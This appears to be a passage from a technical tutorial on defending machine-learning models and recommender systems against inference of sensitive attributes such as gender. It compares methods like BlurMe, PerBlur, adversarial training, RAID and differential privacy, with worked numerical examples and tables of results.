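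Protecting a yes/no answer is harder. If 20% of people said "yes" to the film question and the owner scales each column to a standard deviation of 1, the two answers are 2.5 units apart. With σ = 1 and two possible labels, a certificate covers both answers only if more than about 99.4% of the noisy copies get the same label. For people who meet that condition, switching the film answer can't change the label, which removes the evidence the label-only attack uses. People close to the model's dividing line don't meet the condition, so they don't get this protection.

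*Robust Privacy* also compares its smoothing method with differentially private training. At similar levels of protection, smoothing kept far more accuracy, but the comparison used reconstructed faces, so it doesn't show which method is better for tables. The paper presents the two as complementary, since private training limits what a model retains about its training records, while smoothing limits what each answer reveals. Smoothing doesn't stop someone from collecting many answers and using them to train a copy of the model.

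### Dropping the sensitive column

Removing the sensitive column before training seems the most direct defence. The model can't memorise values that aren't in its training data, and a black-box attacker can't test "yes" and "no" for the film answer because the model no longer takes it as an input.

Dropping a sensitive column may not protect it if the model still uses a proxy for it. If the owner of a model trained on the Adult income dataset drops marital status but keeps the relationship column, an attacker can infer the value "husband" or "wife" and learn that the person is married. The owner therefore has to test the relationship column as well.

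Several weak proxies can together predict a sensitive column that has been dropped, so checking each remaining column's correlation with it is not enough. The owner should train a test model to predict the dropped column from all the others. If the test model does no better than guessing the most common value, there is probably little left for an attacker to use. If it does better, the owner can remove the columns that contribute most to the prediction and repeat the test, although each removal may make the protected model less useful.

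Some models can't serve their purpose without the sensitive column. Fredrikson and colleagues cite research in which the two warfarin genes, together with age and height, explained 54% of the variation in dose. Removing the genes from a genetic dosing model would make it private in that respect, but it could no longer use genetics to set the dose.

### Matching a defence to a leak

Comparing the attack's accuracy on people inside and outside the training data shows which kind of defence to try. If the attack does much better on people inside, the owner should start by reducing memorisation. If it does equally well on both groups and still beats imputation, private training is unlikely to help unless it also damages the model.

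| Defence | Leak it addresses | Main cost | How to re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Memorisation | Accuracy, especially with few records | Compare attacks on people inside and outside the training data, and measure what the model's new errors would do to its users |
| Removing exposed records | Memorisation of those records | Other people may become exposed | Retrain several times, then attack both the removed and the remaining people |
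| Mutual information regularisation | The link between the sensitive attribute and the output | Accuracy, when the penalty is strong enough to matter | Attack each group separately at several values of β |
| Balanced Correlation | Differences in exposure between groups | Training records, and less accurate confidence scores | Attack all the original records and compare the results with guessing from the label |
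| Rounding or withholding scores | Attacks that need confidence scores | Less information for honest users | Run the label-only attack |
| Query limits | Attacks on large numbers of people | Inconvenience for heavy users | Attack the most exposed group within the limit |
| Robust Privacy | What a label reveals about the person it describes | Accuracy, and thousands of model runs per answer | Measure which values fit the label, and compare with imputation |
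| Dropping the sensitive column | Memorisation and direct inference of that column | Accuracy, if the model needs the column | Attack the remaining proxies, then predict the dropped column from them |

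## Protecting the users of a recommender system

People who don't trust a recommender can change the ratings they give it, which protects them even from its operator. The operator can instead change how the system trains or what it releases, but this protects users only from outsiders.

### Adding misleading ratings

Weinsberg and colleagues published a defence, BlurMe, alongside their attack on users' gender. It adds films to a profile that are more typical of the opposite gender. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, set out the steps:

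1. Train a classifier on users who have disclosed their gender. It gives each film a weight, positive if a rating for that film suggests a woman and negative if it suggests a man.
2. Rank the films by weight to make a women's list and a men's list.
3. Add films from the opposite gender's list until the profile is a chosen percentage longer.
4. Give each added film its average rating, or the rating the service would predict for this user.

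Suppose Ben has rated 20 films. The classifier multiplies each rating by the film's weight and adds up the results. His total is −1.5, which converts to an 18% chance that he is a woman. To make his profile 10% longer, BlurMe adds two films from the women's list. If their weights are 0.3 and 0.2 and both have an average rating of 4, they add 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. His total rises to 0.5, which converts to a 62% chance.

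The effect depends on how BlurMe picks films from the list. The greedy version picks the films with the largest weights, and the random version picks films at random. The table shows the attack's accuracy on MovieLens, where always guessing "man" is right about 72% of the time.

| Ratings added | None | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, original study | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
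| Greedy, original study | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| Greedy, reproduction | 76% | 54% | 15% | 2% |
| Greedy, reproduction with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 81% | 78% | 74% | 70% |

An attacker whose guesses were only 2.5% accurate could reverse every guess and be right 97.5% of the time. The attacker would have to know that the service used BlurMe, but Strucks and colleagues found that they could detect this with a simple chart. BlurMe adds the same few films to thousands of profiles, so the number of ratings for one little-known film, *Persuasion*, grew about tenfold.

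The 70% accuracy in the last row is no better than always guessing "man", so the protection is stronger than it looks. Reversing the guesses would only make them worse. With 1% extra ratings, though, rescaling lets the attacker keep nearly all of the original accuracy, so whether adding only a few films protects a user depends on the attacker's choice of classifier.

BlurM(or)e, the revised version, stops adding ratings for a film once its number of ratings has doubled. It also removes some ratings from people who have rated at least 200 films, so the total number of ratings stays about the same. This hides the spikes, but with 10% extra ratings the attack's accuracy is 19%, so an attacker who reversed the guesses would still be right 81% of the time.

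Recommendations seemed to improve slightly. The typical error in predicted ratings fell from 0.877 stars to 0.839 with BlurMe and 0.847 with BlurM(or)e. Slokom warns that such comparisons can mislead if the test data includes the added ratings, which may be easier to predict than real ones.

### Personalised changes

PerBlur, which Slokom and colleagues developed, adds ratings for films that the user could plausibly have watched. For each user, it ranks films by how many people with similar tastes have rated them, then keeps those among the 50 most typical of the opposite gender. For example, it might add a rating for *Gone with the Wind* to the profile of a man who likes period dramas. An optional second step removes about as many ratings as PerBlur added, starting with the films most typical of the user's own gender.

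The AUC scores below are for the attack on MovieLens. The attack scored 0.87 on the original profiles. The aim is to lower the score to 0.5 but no further, because an attacker can reverse the predictions of an attack that scores below 0.5.

| Ratings added | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BlurMe with removal | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| PerBlur | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
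| PerBlur with removal | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Removal accounts for most of the improvement. Personalisation makes each added film slightly less effective at hiding gender, but the changes fit the user's tastes better. The average MovieLens user has rated 166 films, so adding 2% with removal means about three films added and about three deleted. Slokom reports that recommenders trained on the changed profiles performed about as well as before and suggested less stereotypical items.

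The right amount to add depends on the attacker's classifier as well as the data. On music data from Last.fm, adding 1% with removal brought logistic regression's score to 0.53. A support vector machine scored 0.39, which becomes 0.61 if its predictions are reversed.

In these experiments, the attacker trained on unprotected profiles and didn't know about the changes, so an AUC of 0.5 doesn't rule out a stronger attack. A harder test would give the attacker the changed profiles of some people whose gender is known. A new classifier trained on those profiles might learn that the added films now indicate the opposite gender from before. The 97.5% from reversing BlurMe suggests how strong that clue can be.

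*Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) compares PerBlur with a newer method that selects changes by probability. The new method hid gender best when it also removed items, and recommendations became slightly worse. For datasets released to researchers, Slokom also proposes Shuffle-NNN, which shuffles many user preferences but is designed to preserve the similarities between items. Researchers can still use the data to compare recommenders, but it no longer shows exactly who chose what.

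### Correcting ratings before sending them

A user can also adjust their ratings before sending them to the service. The attack by Bhagat and colleagues relies on the average effect of gender on each film's ratings. If the service publishes those effects, the user can cancel them out.

In the earlier example, the expected ratings for films S and T were 4 and 3 from women, and 3 and 3.4 from men. Each correction is half the gap between the groups. A woman who rates S at 4.5 and T at 3 would subtract 0.5 from the first and add 0.2 to the second, sending 4.0 and 3.2. A man who likes S half a star more than the average man, and T exactly as much, would rate them 3.5 and 3.4. He would make the opposite corrections and send the same two numbers.

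*Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014) describes an exchange between user and service that makes inferring a private attribute no more accurate than guessing, while reducing the accuracy of predicted ratings by less than 5%. This guarantee depends on how accurate the underlying model of ratings is. Adjusting a rating also doesn't hide that the user rated the film, and the choice of films can be a strong clue to gender, as it probably was on Flixster.

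*How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (2018) presents a protocol that lets a new user privately learn their own vector and use it to predict ratings. Bhagat and colleagues' attack works by having the user openly answer well-chosen questions from the service, which this protocol makes unnecessary.

### Training against an adversary

An operator can try to remove gender from the user vectors during training. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to predict gender from each vector, while the recommender's training makes that prediction harder. *FedAU2* (2025), which applies the method to recommenders trained across users' own devices, gives the objective as

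min over Θ, max over ω: L_rec − λ × Σ L_adv

Here Θ stands for the recommender's parameters and ω for the adversary's. L_rec is the recommender's error, L_adv is the adversary's error for one user, and λ sets the importance of privacy. Training adjusts ω to reduce L_adv, and adjusts Θ to reduce L_rec while increasing L_adv.

Gradient reversal is a common way to train the recommender and the adversary together. The adversary receives the vector unchanged and calculates how to alter it to make gender easier to predict. The program then flips the sign of the result before passing it back to the recommender. In the earlier example, Ana's vector was (2, 1) and Ben's was (1, 2). If the adversary learns that a larger first number suggests a woman, the reversed signal lowers Ana's first number and raises Ben's. Training to reduce the recommendation error works against these changes, because those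 numbers also predict which films Ana and Ben like.

*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) used adversarial training to remove gender information from a recommender that compresses each user's history into a vector. If the system is already in use, the operator can instead try attribute unlearning, which adjusts the finished vectors to bring those of different groups, such as men and women, closer together. Attribute unlearning doesn't use the original ratings, so it has less information about which differences matter for recommendations.

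### RAID: moving every group to the same distribution

Adversarial training defends against one particular adversary. RAID, by Feng and colleagues, tries to make the vectors of all groups follow the same distribution. If it succeeded completely, no classifier could infer the group from a vector better than by guessing. Training minimises

L_P + η × Σ W₂²(Pᵢ, P*)

L_P is the recommendation error, Pᵢ is the distribution of vectors in group i, P* is the common target, and η sets the strength of the defence. W₂² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance the vectors must move to turn one distribution into the other.

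Suppose each vector is a single number. The women's vectors are at 1 and 3, the men's are at 5 and 7, and three quarters of all users are men. RAID gives the larger group more weight, so it sets the target at 4 and 6. The men's vectors each move by 1 and the women's by 3. This weighting helps preserve recommendations for most users, but it could make them worse for the minority.

The target is the distribution that minimises

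Σ λᵢ × W₂²(Pᵢ, P) − τ × H(P)

where λᵢ is the group's weight and H(P) measures how spread out the target is. The second term keeps all the vectors from collapsing towards one point, which would hide gender but also erase people's tastes. RAID first trains for recommendations alone, then recalculates the target every few rounds and pulls the groups towards it.

### Attacking the protected vectors

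Feng and colleagues tested four defences on the three kinds of recommender and three datasets they had used for their attack, plus KuaiSAR, a dataset from a short-video app. After applying each defence, they trained a new attacker on the protected vectors, which is a much harder test than reusing the adversary from training.

The table gives balanced accuracy for gender, where guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover the three recommenders. The last column gives the average fall, across all attributes and datasets, in a measure of recommendation quality that is higher when the right item is nearer the top of the list.

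| Defence | MovieLens 1M | LFM-2B | Last.fm-360K | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70–75% | 62–68% | 71–73% | |
| Noise added to finished vectors | 43–73% | 33–67% | 67–68% | 59% |
| Attribute unlearning | 49–50% | 45–51% | 70–72% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 52–61% | 57–63% | 51–98% | 15% |
| RAID | 50% | 50% | 49–64% | 6% |

Adversarial training failed to protect the attributes on Last.fm-360K, although Feng and colleagues write that every method protected them to some degree. The new attacker's score rose from 72% without the defence to 98% with it for one recommender, and from 73% to 78% for another. In a separate test on MovieLens, adversarial training raised one attacker's score for age from 62% to 71%.

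A likely reason is that the recommender only has to defeat the adversary it trains against. It can do this by changing how the vectors encode gender, and a new attacker can then learn the new pattern. Feng and colleagues also found this kind of training unstable, so an operator could get a different result from each training run.

RAID did better, but the attack still sometimes beat guessing. On Last.fm-360K, which has 130,046 users, the attacker still scored 64% for gender against LightGCN and between 33% and 48% for age, where guessing scores 33%. On KuaiSAR, RAID reduced the attacker's score for an anonymised attribute with seven categories from 15–24% to 11–13%, about the level of guessing.

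Feng and colleagues also tried other attackers on MovieLens, including decision trees, nearest neighbours and deeper networks. None scored above 54% for gender after RAID. One support vector machine scored 41%, but reversing its guesses would give 59%. Increasing the share of users whose genders the attacker knew from a fifth to four fifths raised the score only from 50% to 53%.

The average loss of 6% includes cases where RAID changed little. For LightGCN on Last.fm-360K, recommendations were as good as before, but much of the information about gender remained. On MovieLens, where RAID left the attack no better than guessing at predicting gender, the loss was larger. The researchers hid one film that each user had rated and checked whether it appeared in the top ten recommendations. For one recommender, the hidden film appeared for 10.4% of users without a defence and 8.9% with RAID.

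Feng and colleagues argue that defences work better during training than afterwards. Adding noise after training substantially reduced recommendation quality, but attribute unlearning, which is also applied to the finished model, reduced it less than adversarial training did. Attribute unlearning also protected gender about as well as RAID on the two smaller datasets in the table, though it barely protected gender on Last.fm-360K. An operator who can't retrain could reasonably try it first.

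Every method that hides a particular attribute requires its value for at least some users. A service that has never asked users for their gender would have to start collecting or inferring it in order to hide it.

### Protecting several attributes

A vector that hides gender may still reveal age, because the training did not target age. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) uses adversarial training to remove information about several attributes at once.

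Feng and colleagues compared simultaneous adversarial training with RAID, which they applied to age and then gender. The attacker's combined score fell from 72% to 47% with simultaneous adversarial training and to 43% with RAID. If the combined score is an average of the two attributes, guessing would give about 42%, so both results look good. But a combined score can't show whether hiding gender made age easier to infer again. The researchers also didn't report an attack on age against a model protected only for gender, which would directly test whether protecting one attribute exposes another. An operator should test an attack on each sensitive attribute separately after each change.

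### Differential privacy for one rating or a whole user

Private recommenders date back at least to McSherry and Mironov (2009), who adapted leading methods from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. They added noise when learning how films relate to one another, then combined those relationships with each person's own ratings to make recommendations. Slokom describes later designs that add noise to the item vectors or to the ratings before training.

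The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If it is a single rating, someone who sees the output can't learn much about whether Dev rated film R. But his gender shows in the pattern of all his ratings. If he has k ratings, the simplest calculation gives

ε for the whole user = k × ε for one rating

For the average MovieLens user, an ε of 0.1 per rating seems strong but adds up to 16.6 for the whole profile. Reducing the total to 1 would require an ε of about 0.006 per rating, which takes roughly 17 times as much noise. Limiting how many ratings each person contributes reduces the noise needed, but the system then learns less from its most active users.

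Protecting a whole user also conflicts with personalisation. If replacing Dev's entire history barely changed his recommendations, they would no longer reflect his tastes. A system can avoid this conflict by applying the guarantee only to what it shares with others, such as item vectors, and calculating each user's vector privately. The guarantee then doesn't cover Dev's vector or recommendations. The item vectors can still contain general patterns that help an attacker infer someone's gender from their tastes.

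Feng and colleagues tested a cruder method, which adds noise to the finished vectors. For one MovieLens recommender, the noise cut the share of hidden films in the top ten from 10.6% to 1.5%, yet the attacker still scored 73% for gender. On LFM-2B, it reduced another of the attacker's scores from 62% to 33%. That drop may be a fault in the test, because reversing the attacker's guesses would give 67%, which is higher than the score before the defence. These results are poor evidence about systems that add noise during training.

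### Recommenders built on language models

Defences for user vectors don't protect a prompt that states someone's age, gender and favourite films in words. Wang and colleagues describe an existing precaution where the service converts the prompt into vectors before sending it to the language model. Their attack gets around this by intercepting the logits the model returns. *PGPO* protects another part of the system by disguising item descriptions.

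Some simpler defenses follow from how the attack works, but Wang and colleagues don't establish how effective these would be. The operator could keep the logits on a protected server and leave age and gender out of the prompt unless they clearly improve recommendations. A model that answers "yes" or "no" could return only the scores for those two words instead of those for its whole vocabulary. BlurMe could still add misleading titles to the user's history, but that would achieve little if the same prompt stated the user's gender.

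### What a user's history still reveals

Changing the vectors doesn't change the ratings they came from. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the original data. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that film ratings follow gender stereotypes closely, so someone who knows the stereotypes could infer a person's gender from their ratings. RAID therefore offers no protection if someone steals the rating table or reads a user's public reviews.

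The history can still affect recommendations after the operator has protected the user vectors, because many services leave out films the user has already seen. If the user vectors contained no information about gender, a list calculated only from them and the item vectors wouldn't either, but a list filtered by history might. The operator should therefore repeat the attack on the lists that users receive.
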